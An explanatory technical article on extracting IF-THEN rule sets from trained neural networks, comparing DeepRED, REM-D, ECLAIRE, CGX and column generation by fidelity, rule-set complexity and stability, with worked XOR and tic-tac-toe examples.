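# Rule-based surrogate models of deep neural networks: alignment, complexity and stability as criteria for explanations

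## What is a rule-based surrogate of a neural network, and what are its three weaknesses?

A rule-based surrogate is a set of IF-THEN rules that imitates a trained neural network. The network still makes the predictions, and people read the rules to learn how it makes them. People usually argue for surrogates by pointing to fields such as medicine and finance, where a hidden fault in a model can lead to deaths or financial losses. In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) counted 81 distinct methods for extracting such rules, the earliest from 1988. Most of these methods suit only small networks.

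For a long time researchers judged a surrogate mainly by how closely its predictions matched the network's. Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023) argued in *CGXPLAIN* that a close match can hide three weaknesses, in alignment, complexity and stability. "Alignment" here is unrelated to its usual meaning in AI, which is agreement between a system's goals and human intentions.

### Networks and rules

A feed-forward network consists of layers of simple units. The input layer holds the features of one sample, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, as numbers. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function $g$. The result is the unit's activation:

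$$a_i = g\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + \theta_i\Big)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the bias. A common choice for $g$ is the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any sum $z$ to a value between 0 and 1. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and a deep network has several. The output layer usually has one unit per class, and the network predicts the class whose unit has the highest activation. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the predictions on labelled samples come close to the labels.

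Anyone can inspect a network's parameters, but this helps surprisingly little in understanding the network. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives three reasons. First, even the networks of that time had hundreds or thousands of parameters. Second, the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others, so it can't be determined in isolation. Third, the hidden units rarely represent anything a doctor or banker would recognise, because a meaningful feature is often a pattern across many units, and a single unit contributes to many features.

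In a tiny network the translation into rules can be exact. Craven's example has five yes/no inputs, no hidden layer and one output unit, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. The output is 1 when the sum is above zero. Three rules describe it completely:

- IF $x_1$ AND $x_2$ AND $x_3$ THEN 1
- IF $x_1$ AND $x_2$ AND NOT $x_5$ THEN 1
- IF $x_1$ AND $x_3$ AND NOT $x_5$ THEN 1

In the second rule, inputs 1 and 2 contribute 10 and the bias subtracts 9, leaving a sum of 1. Input 3 can only increase this sum and input 4 has no weight, so the output is 1 whatever their values. Without "NOT $x_5$", the sum could fall to −3 and the rule would be false. For networks with hidden layers and continuous inputs, extraction methods generally produce only an approximation.

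For continuous features, each term of a rule compares one feature with a threshold. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, write a rule in this form:

$$\text{IF } (x_i > v_i) \wedge (x_j \le v_j) \wedge \dots \wedge (x_n > v_n) \text{ THEN } l_k$$

The terms joined by AND form the premise, and the class $l_k$ is the conclusion. A rule set is an unordered collection of such rules. The rules for a single class form an OR of ANDs, called disjunctive normal form. When several rules apply to the same sample and disagree, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use a majority vote. They assign a default class to any sample that no rule covers.

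A rule set of this kind is a global explanation, which describes the network's behaviour across all inputs. Local methods explain one prediction at a time. Two widely used ones, SHAP and LIME, do this by scoring how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Of the 81 methods in the review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues, 78 are global. A global rule set can also help explain a single prediction, because readers can look up which rules applied to a particular patient.

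### Fidelity and accuracy

A surrogate has two scores that are easy to mix up. Fidelity is the share of samples on which it predicts the same class as the network. Accuracy is the share on which it predicts the true label. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, defined them side by side:

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - P\big(f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)\big) \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - P\big(f_R(x) \neq h(x)\big)$$

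Here $f_R(x)$ is the class the rules give to a test sample $x$, $f_N(x)$ is the class the network gives it, and $h(x)$ is the correct class. In an example with ten invented samples, the scores differ.

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
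| Surrogate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network is wrong on samples 3, 4, 5 and 10, so its accuracy is 60%. The surrogate gives the same output as the network on every sample except 10, which it gets right. Its fidelity is therefore 90% and its accuracy is 70%.

On sample 10, the surrogate is right and the network is wrong, so raising fidelity to 100% would lower accuracy to the network's own 60%. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and traced it to a confusion of goals. Someone who uses the network only to get a readable and accurate classifier has no reason to care about fidelity. But if the goal is to understand the network, accuracy is irrelevant, and a surrogate that is more accurate than its network is a bad sign, because its rules no longer describe how the network works.

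Surrogates meant as explanations serve the second goal, and the distinction matters when the network itself is often wrong. For example, Hemker and colleagues trained a network on FICO, a dataset of 10,459 applications for home-equity credit, to predict who will repay. The network was right only a little over 70% of the time. Their best rule set reached a fidelity of 92.4% and an accuracy of 71.4%, so it closely copies a mediocre model, as an explanation of that model should.

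### Why researchers turned to the hidden layers

The standard way to sort extraction methods is by how much of the network's interior they use. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced this classification.

Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to input samples and the classes the network predicts for them. Decompositional methods, in the original sense, extract rules for every hidden and output unit separately and then combine them into rules that run from inputs to classes. More recent authors also use the term for methods that draw on the activations of whole hidden layers. Eclectic methods mix the two approaches, for instance by examining the hidden units while extracting rules that link inputs directly to outputs. In the older literature, Craven calls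 decompositional methods "local" and pedagogical ones "global".

The pedagogical route is simpler and faster, and it works on any classifier. The argument for the harder, decompositional route is that a deep network's hidden layers combine the raw inputs into useful intermediate features, which a method that treats the network as a black box can't use. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen tested this idea in *DeepRED* (2016) on a parity task with eight binary inputs, where the class depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even. They built a network by hand to solve the task and gave each kind of method up to 150 of the 256 possible inputs. A decision tree fitted to the network's predictions never did better than chance on unseen inputs. DeepRED, their decompositional method, reproduced the network without error when it had all 150.

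However, parity is close to a best case for hidden layers. On another artificial task, which a decision tree can represent easily, the black-box tree had higher fidelity than DeepRED and used fewer terms.

### The XOR task

Much of the later work uses a smaller relative of parity. The XOR dataset has 1,000 points with ten features each, and every feature is an independent random number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The label depends on the first two features alone:

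$$y = \text{round}(x_1) \oplus \text{round}(x_2)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for exclusive or: the label is 1 when exactly one of the two rounded values is 1. The other eight features are noise. Two rules with two terms each solve the task:

- IF $x_1 > 0.5$ AND $x_2 \le 0.5$ THEN 1
- IF $x_1 \le 0.5$ AND $x_2 > 0.5$ THEN 1

Every other point gets the default class, 0. Describing class 0 explicitly would take two more rules, one for points where both features are above 0.5 and one for points where neither is.

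A person can check this at a glance, yet standard decision-tree learners fail on it. They grow a tree one split at a time, each time choosing the split that gives the most information about the class. Suppose the first split is $x_1 > 0.5$. Half the points on either side still have label 1, because $x_2$ is as likely to be high as low. The split therefore gives no information about the class, and neither does a split at any other threshold on $x_1$ or $x_2$. These two features are informative only together, so at the first step they look no better than the eight irrelevant features, and chance patterns in the sample determine which split the learner chooses.

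Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on this task, and it classified 96.6% of test points correctly. They then trained C5.0, a common tree learner, to imitate the network using only its inputs and predictions. C5.0 returned a single rule with no conditions, which puts every point in the same class and has a fidelity of 53%. Their decompositional method, ECLAIRE, applies C5.0 to the hidden layers and reached a fidelity of 91.4%.

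A later result casts doubt on this apparent advantage of using hidden layers. Hemker and colleagues ran three other rule learners on XOR as pure black-box methods. RIPPER, which builds its rule set greedily, one rule after another, did hardly better than C5.0, with a fidelity of 53.5%. But Bayesian Rule Sets reached 91.3%, and the pedagogical version of their own column generation explainer, CGX, reached 92.4%. Adding the hidden layers did not improve CGX any further. C5.0 and RIPPER probably failed because they search greedily, committing to one step at a time, so their failures are poor evidence that XOR requires looking inside the network.

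### The three weaknesses

**Alignment.** A surrogate may have learned from different variables than the network did, which Hemker and colleagues attribute to dependence among the features. Suppose two genes rise and fall together in nearly every patient, and the network relies on the first. Rules that test the second will predict almost the same classes, so fidelity stays high, but a doctor who reads the rules will wrongly conclude that the network relies on the second gene. Hemker and colleagues therefore count fidelity as only half of alignment. The other half is feature alignment, the extent to which the surrogate and the network rely on the same inputs.

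**Complexity.** A rule set can grow too large to read. The proposed cause is that most extraction methods optimise a single objective, usually accuracy, and so don't penalise extra rules. On XOR, where two rules are enough, a variant of DeepRED averaged about 9,150 rules in the experiments of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, and its successor REM-D averaged 3,337. Diederich (2008) had already warned in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* that the large rule sets extracted from neural networks explain little or nothing. Hemker and colleagues measure complexity as the total number of terms in all the rules. They note that limiting the depth of the trees reduces this number but significantly lowers performance.

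**Stability.** Two extractions from the same network can produce different rules, leaving the reader unsure which to believe. The decision tree is again the suspected cause. A different split near the top changes which samples reach every branch below it, so a small disturbance can change most of the tree. Hemker and colleagues require the rule sets to be identical when only the random seed changes and the network and data stay fixed. The 1995 survey used a looser criterion called "consistency", under which rules extracted after different training sessions should classify unseen samples alike, so two quite different rule sets could meet it.

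Hemker and colleagues suspect that all three weaknesses come mostly from one component, the intermediate model. This is the rule learner that an extraction method calls at each step, and in earlier decompositional methods it was nearly always a decision tree. The XOR results partly support this, since choosing the right rule learner was enough to make the black-box approach work there. But the rule learner can't be the only cause, because ECLAIRE and REM-D both used C5.0 trees in the 2021 experiments, and ECLAIRE needed 87 rules on XOR while REM-D needed thousands. The two methods differed mainly in the substitution step, which rewrites rules about hidden activations as rules about the input features. Correlated features can also mislead learners other than trees. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, the network's predictions alone give any rule learner little basis for choosing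 between them.

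## How do decompositional methods turn hidden layers into rules?

A decompositional method begins by running the training samples through the trained network and recording the activation of every hidden unit. This gives a table for each layer, with one row per sample and one column per unit, and an ordinary rule learner can train on these tables. The resulting rules refer to hidden units, as in "IF unit 2 is above 0.5", so a substitution step then translates them into rules about the input features.

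Zilke and colleagues built DeepRED on CRED, a method that Sato and Tsukimoto published in 2001 for networks with one hidden layer. REM-D and ECLAIRE followed in 2021, and all four methods rely on decision trees.

### How a decision tree produces rules

A tree learner such as C4.5, or its successor C5.0, keeps splitting the samples at the feature and threshold that best separate the classes, until each part is nearly all one class or too small to split. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf gives one rule, with the tests along the path as its terms and the most common class at the leaf as its conclusion.

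The common learners define the "best" split in nearly the same way, as Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion*, explain. Let $p$ be the share of the smaller class in a group. An impurity function $G(p)$ is 0 when the group contains only one class and 1 when the classes are equally common. C4.5 uses entropy for $G$, and another popular learner, CART, uses $G(p) = 4p(1-p)$. The learner picks the split with the largest purity gain:

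$$\text{gain} = G(p) - \big(q_L\,G(p_L) + q_R\,G(p_R)\big)$$

Here $q_L$ and $q_R$ are the shares of samples that go to the left and right. If there are 50 samples of each class and a split sends 40 of class 1 and 10 of class 0 to the left, the smaller class makes up 20% of each side. With CART's function, impurity falls from 1 to 0.64, a gain of 0.36. Splitting the XOR data on $x_1$ leaves each class at 50% on both sides, so the gain is zero.

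Blanc and colleagues note that for random yes/no features, the feature with the largest gain is always the one most strongly correlated with the class. In XOR, every feature has zero correlation with the class. A tree with four leaves would solve the task exactly, but a greedy learner with $n$ features may build a complete tree, with on the order of $2^n$ leaves, before it does better than guessing. To fix this, Blanc and colleagues propose a criterion that also counts correlations between the class and small subsets of features, which C4.5 and C5.0 do not consider.

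Blanc, Lange and Tan concede in *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) that one could argue that real data is unlikely to be "parity-like". They put more weight on the limits they proved for monotone functions, where raising a feature can never lower the output.

### Why the same learner can succeed on hidden layers

In *xDNN(ASP)*, Trieu and Son (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers on XOR with two binary inputs, an example small enough to follow by hand. The table lists the activations of two units, here called A and B, one from each hidden layer.

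| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Unit A (first hidden layer) | Unit B (second hidden layer) | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.223 | −0.441 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.746 | −0.231 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.702 | 0.521 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.923 | −0.372 | 0 |

A single threshold on B separates the classes, with class 0 at or below −0.372. One layer down, C5.0 derives the rule that B is at or below this threshold when A is at most 0.223 or above 0.746. A is at most 0.223 only when both inputs are 0, and above 0.746 only when both are 1.

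A greedy tree can find each of these steps, because the network has in effect broken XOR into pieces where a single split already helps. For the target "both inputs are 0", for instance, a split on $x_1$ has a gain of 0.25 with CART's function, because $x_1 = 1$ rules the target out.

### Term-wise substitution: DeepRED and REM-D

DeepRED works backwards from the output, one class at a time:

1. Start with the rule "IF the output unit for this class is above 0.5 THEN predict this class".
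2. List the distinct terms in the current rules. For each term, mark every training sample as true or false.
3. Train C4.5 to predict these marks from the activations one layer down, and keep the resulting rules.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rules refer to the input features.
5. Merge the layers, starting from the output, by replacing each term with the rules found for it.

During merging, DeepRED deletes redundant terms and impossible rules, such as one that requires a feature to be both below 0.1 and above 0.2.

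The merging step is where the rules multiply. In an example that Zilke and colleagues use to explain CRED, a rule has the premise $h_2 > 0.5$ AND $h_1 \le 0.6$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are hidden units. A further tree finds three sets of input conditions under which $h_2 > 0.5$ is true. Suppose another tree finds four for $h_1 \le 0.6$. The merged premise then needs one of the three and one of the four:

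$$(a_1 \vee a_2 \vee a_3) \wedge (b_1 \vee b_2 \vee b_3 \vee b_4) \;\Rightarrow\; 3 \times 4 = 12 \text{ rules}$$

In a deeper network, each of the 12 rules expands in the same way at the next layer. If each has two terms, which again become 3 and 4 rules, the total is 144, and one layer further it is 1,728. The number grows even faster when the rules also get longer. If every term becomes three rules with two terms each, one rule with two terms turns into 9 rules with four terms, then 729 rules with eight terms, then about 4.8 million rules. Deleting impossible rules and redundant terms reduces these numbers, but growth remains exponential in the worst case.

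The DeepRED experiments ran into this problem on quite small networks. Zilke and colleagues allowed each run 10 gigabytes of memory and 24 hours, and about 46% of the runs hit one of the limits. Most of those runs ran out of memory while merging. Before extracting rules, they could use a pruning technique called RxREN, which drops the least important inputs as long as the network's accuracy doesn't fall by more than a set amount. In eight of 13 cases, DeepRED could finish only with this pruning.

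REM-D keeps the term-wise scheme but replaces C4.5 with C5.0 and saves memory by substituting rules as soon as it extracts them. Shams, Dimanov and colleagues (2021), in *REM*, designed it for cancer research, so that clinicians could adjust the rules extracted from a network and combine them with rules from other sources, such as medical guidelines. From a network that distinguishes two types of breast tumour using 1,004 gene-expression values, REM-D extracted a median of 137 rules, and extraction took under three minutes. Term-wise substitution therefore doesn't always produce an unmanageable number of rules, although the size of the rule sets varied widely between runs.

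### Clause-wise substitution: ECLAIRE

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoided the multiplication by treating a whole premise as one true/false question. ECLAIRE handles each hidden layer separately:

1. Record the layer's activations for every training sample, and label each sample with the class the network predicts.
2. Train C5.0 on this table to get rules that lead from hidden units to classes.
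3. Take one of these rules and check for every training sample whether its premise is true.
4. Train C5.0 again, this time to predict the true/false answers from the input features.
5. Keep the new rules that conclude "true", and give them the class of the hidden-layer rule they replace.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every rule, do the same for every hidden layer, and pool the results.

The rule counts now add instead of multiplying. If one hidden-layer rule becomes 3 input rules and another becomes 4, the total is 7. A computer can process the layers in parallel because none depends on another's result. Depth also adds no further approximations to a rule, since each final rule comes from two fitted trees regardless of the number of hidden layers.

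Translating premises directly into conditions on the inputs can fail, however, as in the small XOR network above. The premise "B is at most −0.372" is true exactly when the XOR of the inputs is 0. To translate it in one step, C5.0 would have to learn XOR from the raw inputs, where it finds no useful split. The rules from the first hidden layer avoid this problem because "A is at most 0.223" means that both inputs are 0. ECLAIRE therefore needs at least one layer whose rules a greedy tree can translate, and using every layer makes it more likely to have one.

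Pooling also changes how people should read the rules. The paths of a single tree never overlap, so in CRED only one rule applies to any sample. In ECLAIRE a sample may satisfy many rules from several layers, and the majority decides the prediction. A patient who meets the premise of a rule for one tumour type can still be predicted to have the other, if most of the rules that apply predict it. A reader has to look at all of those rules to explain the prediction fully.

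Tasks with many classes are also difficult because fewer samples satisfy any one premise, so in step 4 C5.0 has to learn a target that is almost always false. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that this is why ECLAIRE did worse than plain C5.0 at recognising the 26 letters of the alphabet. When they added the input features as one more layer, ECLAIRE did better than plain C5.0.

### Runtime and the size of the rule set

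ECLAIRE comes with a proven bound on its runtime. Let $N$ be the number of training samples, $d$ the number of hidden layers, and $m$ the largest number of units in any layer, counting the inputs. The theorem assumes that the rules come from a tree grown greedily from the top, and that training this tree takes time proportional to at most $N^{p_n} m^{p_m}$, for some whole numbers $p_n$ and $p_m$. ECLAIRE's runtime is then

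$$O\big(d\,N^{\max(3,\;p_n+1)}\,m^{p_m}\big)$$

For C5.0, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues take the training time to be proportional to $N^2m$, which gives $O(dN^3m)$.

The proof uses the fact that every leaf of a tree holds at least one training sample. A tree therefore has at most $N$ leaves and yields at most $N$ rules, each with at most $N-1$ terms. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE trains one tree on the activations and at most $N$ more on the inputs, which takes about $N \times N^2m$ operations. Checking up to $N$ premises, with up to $N-1$ terms each, on $N$ samples adds another $N^3$. Doubling the number of layers thus at most doubles the bound, while doubling the number of samples multiplies it by eight.

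This is a large improvement on the exponential worst case of DeepRED and REM-D, but a polynomial runtime doesn't guarantee a readable rule set. By the same counting argument, each layer could contribute up to $N^2$ rules. On MiniBooNE, a particle physics dataset with 130,065 samples, ECLAIRE returned nearly 1,500 rules. The theorem also covers only tree learners, so a version of ECLAIRE using a different intermediate model would need its own analysis.

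Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried four ways to limit growth, all on MiniBooNE:

- **Less training data.** Extracting from half the samples roughly halved both the runtime and the number of rules, and fidelity fell by no more than half a percentage point.
- **Fewer layers.** Using only every third hidden layer had a similar effect, also at a very small cost in fidelity.
- **Dropping weak rules.** A rule's confidence is the share of the samples satisfying its premise that belong to its class. Discarding the 25% of hidden-layer rules with the lowest confidence barely changed fidelity.
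- **Larger minimum splits.** The parameter $\mu$ is the number of samples a group must contain before C5.0 may split it. Raising it can shrink the rule set drastically, but sometimes at a real cost in fidelity.

The first three results suggest that many of ECLAIRE's rules add almost nothing. They come from a single dataset and a single network, though.

ECLAIRE is sensitive to $\mu$, and the ECLAIRE paper calls having to tune it for each task a clear limitation. The paper recommends values between 0.001% and 0.01% of the training samples, but on a small dataset this is less than one sample. Its own best settings were also higher, at 0.08% on MiniBooNE and about 0.3% on MAGIC, another physics dataset. The paper chose $\mu$ by performance on the test data, for both ECLAIRE and its competitors, so the published scores are probably somewhat optimistic. DeepRED and REM-D needed much larger values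 to finish within six hours, such as 700 samples on MAGIC, which made their rules cruder.

### Where the three weaknesses enter

These methods train trees on recorded activations without using the network's weights. A tree selects whichever unit best predicts its target, which could be a unit that correlates with the class but has outgoing weights close to zero, so the network hardly uses it. Alignment can therefore fail before any substitution takes place. It can fail again during substitution if the tree selects an input that is only correlated with the one the network uses.

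Substitution also introduces errors, because the inputs rarely reproduce a hidden term perfectly. Hemker and colleagues point out that recursive substitution passes these errors down the layers. If each of three substitutions were right for 95% of samples, and their errors were independent, all three would be right for only about 86%. Hemker and colleagues also apply this criticism to ECLAIRE, but its published algorithm goes directly from each hidden layer to the inputs, much as their own CGX does.

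In DeepRED and REM-D, excess complexity comes mainly from the merging step. ECLAIRE accumulates rules more slowly, but different layers can contribute nearly equivalent rules, and it has no step that removes the redundant ones.

In DeepRED and REM-D, instability starts with the trees, because the threshold chosen in one layer becomes the target for the tree in the layer below. A slightly different split near the output therefore changes all the trees beneath it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that term-wise merging then multiplies these differences, which would explain why REM-D's rule counts vary so much more than ECLAIRE's. Shams and colleagues had instead suspected that the variation came from the networks, some of which might have hidden layers that are easier to interpret.

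### Newer methods and larger networks

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 avoid substitution or change what the rules start from. Trieu and Son's system, xDNN(ASP), trains C5.0 trees layer by layer, much as DeepRED does, but keeps the layers linked instead of substituting their rules into one another. It stores all the rules together as an answer set program, a kind of logic program from which a solver derives every fact that follows for a given input. In the XOR example, the program contains separate rules for B, for A and for the inputs, and a user can trace a prediction through them. Because there is no substitution to multiply the rules, the program grows only in proportion to the size of the network, according to Trieu and Son. They admit that it may still be hard to read directly.

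The program is perhaps more useful as a diagnostic tool. Trieu and Son scored each hidden unit by how often it appears in the premises and conclusions of the rules, and found that only a few of one network's 128 hidden units mattered. They then trained a new network with 10 hidden units, and it was as accurate as the original.

The evidence for xDNN(ASP) is thin so far. Trieu and Son tested it on two artificial tasks with ten features, and the main experiments used a network with a single hidden layer, where multiplication across layers can't arise. They also define fidelity differently, by comparing the rules' accuracy with the network's. This can be misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time may disagree on as many as 20% of samples.

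Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, use only one hidden layer, which the user selects. For every unit in that layer and every class, their method searches for the threshold $t$ with the highest purity:

$$\text{purity}(t) = \text{share of the class at or above } t \;+\; \text{share of all other samples below } t$$

A useless threshold scores about 1 and a perfect one scores 2. The method keeps the best units for each class, turns every on/off pattern that occurs among them into a rule, and uses a decision tree to condense the rules. It then relates the hidden units to the input. For text, it does this by masking a word and checking whether a term that was true becomes false.

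This approach let Geng and colleagues work with DistilBERT, a language model with six layers and about 66 million parameters, which they used to sort tweets into four emotions. They obtained 114 rules about hidden units in the last layer, which were right 80.58% of the time, compared with 80.59% for the network. Once translated into words, the rules for sadness reached an F1 score of 0.499, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.297 for a standard list of emotion words. The translation still seems to lose much of what the network has learned.

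*Bern2Edge* (2026) generates candidate rules without decision trees. It uses networks whose activation functions are learned Bernstein polynomials, and derives the candidates from the shape of these curves. The drawback is that it depends on this special type of network.

Apart from DistilBERT, the networks in this line of work are small. DeepRED's largest input was an image of 784 pixels, and that network had hidden layers of 10 and 5 units. The breast cancer networks used for REM-D and ECLAIRE had about 1,000 inputs and hidden layers of 128 and 16 units, which gives roughly 130,000 weights and biases. The MiniBooNE network had five hidden layers but fewer weights. DistilBERT has about 500 times as many parameters as the breast cancer networks. Geng and colleagues report that earlier methods couldn't handle a model of that size efficiently, and they attribute this to exponential growth.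 That explanation fits DeepRED and REM-D but not ECLAIRE, whose runtime is polynomial. For ECLAIRE, the greater obstacle may be the input, because a threshold on one number in a text model's input means nothing to a reader.

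## How does column generation produce shorter and repeatable rules?

Column generation can replace the greedy decision tree as the rule learner. It chooses a rule set by solving a single optimisation problem with an explicit limit on size, and it compares whole rules instead of single splits. Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018) developed this rule learner in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* as a stand-alone classifier trained on true labels. CGX applies the same learner to a network's predictions.

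### A rule set as an optimisation problem

The method needs yes/no features, so it first converts each numeric feature into comparisons with thresholds. Dash and colleagues use the feature's deciles, the nine values that divide the samples into ten equal groups. Each threshold gives two possible terms, "above" and "at or below". The ten features of the XOR dataset would give 180 terms, which can form 955,860 combinations of three terms and $2^{180}$ combinations of any length.

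The rules describe only one class. A sample gets class 1 if at least one rule applies to it, and class 0 otherwise, so there is no majority vote as in ECLAIRE. Let $P$ be the set of samples with label 1 and $Z$ the set with label 0. Dash and colleagues measure errors with the Hamming loss, which counts how many rules someone would have to add or remove to correct each mistake:

- A sample in $P$ that no rule covers adds 1, because one more rule would fix it.
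- A sample in $Z$ adds 1 for every rule that applies to it, because all of those rules would have to go.

Every rule also has a cost, equal to one plus its number of terms, and the user sets a bound $C$ on the total cost. The best rule set is then the solution of this integer program:

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\;\; \sum_{i \in P} \xi_i + \sum_{i \in Z}\sum_{k \in K_i} w_k$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \xi_i + \sum_{k \in K_i} w_k \ge 1 \;\;(i \in P), \qquad \sum_{k \in K} c_k w_k \le C, \qquad w_k \in \{0,1\}$$

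Here $K$ is the set of all possible rules, and $K_i$ contains those that cover sample $i$. The variable $w_k$ is 1 if the rule set includes rule $k$, and $c_k$ is the cost of that rule. The variable $\xi_i$, which can't be negative, is 1 if the rules miss positive sample $i$. The first constraint requires every positive sample either to have a rule that covers it or to count as an error.

XOR on four points shows how the bound works. The points 01 and 10 have label 1, and 00 and 11 have label 0. Let A be the rule "$x_1 = 1$ AND $x_2 = 0$" and B the rule "$x_1 = 0$ AND $x_2 = 1$". Each rule has two terms, so it has complexity 3.

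| Rule set | Cost | Missed positives | Rules applying to negatives | Hamming loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "$x_1 = 1$" and "$x_2 = 1$" | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A and "$x_2 = 1$" | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact solution has complexity 6, which exceeds the limit $C = 5$, and the lowest possible loss within that limit is 1. The third rule set misclassifies only the point 11, but its loss is 2 because both rules apply to that point. The Hamming loss can therefore exceed the number of errors, but it is never smaller.

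### Finding good rules without listing them all

The integer program has one variable for every possible rule, so solving it directly is practical only for very small datasets. Column generation avoids writing most of these variables down. The name comes from the table of constraints, in which every variable has its own column. The procedure has four steps:

1. Allow each $w_k$ to be a fraction. This gives the linear relaxation, which is much easier to solve than the integer program.
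2. Solve the relaxation using only a small set of candidate rules.
3. Search for a missing rule that could lower the loss, add it to the candidates, and return to step 2.
4. When no such rule exists, require each $w_k$ to be 0 or 1 again, and solve the integer program over the collected candidates.

Step 3 relies on dual variables. Solving a linear program also yields one dual variable per constraint, which measures how quickly the loss would fall if that constraint were slightly looser. The dual variable $\mu_i$ belongs to positive sample $i$ and is the value of covering that sample a little more. The dual variable $\lambda$ belongs to the size limit and is the value of a little more room under $C$. Together they give the reduced cost of a missing rule, the rate at which the loss would change as the rule enters:

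$$\text{reduced cost} = \sum_{i \in Z} \delta_i - \sum_{i \in P} \mu_i \delta_i + \lambda c$$

Here $\delta_i$ is 1 if the rule applies to sample $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $c$ is the rule's complexity cost. The first sum counts the negative samples the rule would wrongly cover. The second is the value of the positives it would cover, and the last term penalizes the rule for the share of the complexity budget it uses. Only a rule with a negative reduced cost can improve the current solution.

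Checking every possible rule is out of the question, so Dash and colleagues find the one with the lowest reduced cost by solving another integer program, the pricing problem:

$$\min_{z,\,\delta}\;\; \lambda\Big(1 + \sum_{j \in J} z_j\Big) - \sum_{i \in P}\mu_i\delta_i + \sum_{i \in Z}\delta_i$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \delta_i + z_j \le 1 \;\;(i \in P,\; j \in S_i), \qquad \delta_i \ge 1 - \sum_{j \in S_i} z_j \;\;(i \in Z), \qquad \sum_{j \in J} z_j \le D$$

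$J$ is the set of available terms, and $z_j$ is 1 if the new rule contains term $j$ and 0 otherwise. $S_i$ is the set of terms that are false for sample $i$, and $D$ is the maximum rule length. As before, $\delta_i$ can't be negative. The first two constraints make the terms behave as an AND: a positive sample can't count as covered if the rule contains any term that is false for it, and a negative sample must count as covered if the rule contains no such term.

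### The four points, round by round

The table shows the procedure applied to the four XOR points with $C = 5$, starting with no rules and adding one at a time.

| Round | Candidates | $\mu$ for 01 | $\mu$ for 10 | $\lambda$ | Reduced cost of A | Reduced cost of B | Reduced cost of "$x_1 = 1$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
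| 3 | A, B | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

In round 1 both positives are uncovered, so each has a dual of 1. The size limit isn't binding yet, so $\lambda$ is 0. Rule A covers one positive and no negatives, so its reduced cost is −1 and it is added. The one-term rule "$x_1 = 1$" covers one positive and one negative, so its reduced cost is 0 and it is not added.

Terms that look useless on their own are what defeats a greedy tree on XOR, but the pricing problem can score the pair directly.

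In round 2 the dual for point 10 is 0, because rule A already covers that point and covering it again would not reduce the loss. Rule B enters. In round 3 the two rules have a total complexity of 6, which exceeds $C$, so the relaxation uses fractions of them, for example 5/6 of each, and the loss is 1/3. One more unit of $C$ would allow both rules in full and remove the remaining loss, so the dual $\lambda$ is 1/3. No missing rule has a negative reduced cost, so the search stops.

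The fractional solution can't be used as a rule set, but it gives a lower bound on the loss of any actual rule set. That loss must be a whole number no lower than the relaxation's 1/3, so it is at least 1. Choosing A alone gives a loss of 1, so it is optimal. In larger problems, the gap between the lower bound and the chosen rules' loss limits how much worse the rules can be than the best possible set. The trees in DeepRED, REM-D and ECLAIRE don't provide such a bound.

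Even a provably optimal rule set may not be unique. With $C = 5$, rule A alone, rule B alone, and A together with "$x_2 = 1$" all have the same loss.

### Short rules in practice

Dash and colleagues tested the method on 15 datasets against three other rule learners that also control the size of their rule sets. Column generation was consistently more accurate at a given level of complexity on seven datasets, while each of the others was on at most two. Compared with RIPPER, which is designed only for accuracy, column generation was at most one percentage point less accurate on any dataset, and its rule sets were often much smaller. On a bank-marketing dataset, both methods were about 90% accurate, but the average complexity of the rule sets was 9.9 for column generation and 56.4 for RIPPER.

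The tic-tac-toe dataset is a useful test because the correct rules are known. The task is to decide from a final board position whether X has won. Column generation classified every position correctly, with a total complexity of exactly 32. That is the complexity of eight three-term rules, one for each winning line on the board.

In *Model explanations via column generation*, Rahul Nair of IBM Research extracted rules that lacked the two diagonals and included some superfluous conditions. Nair also found the rules sensitive to the choice of $C$ and warned that $C$ is hard to tune without some way to check the rules.

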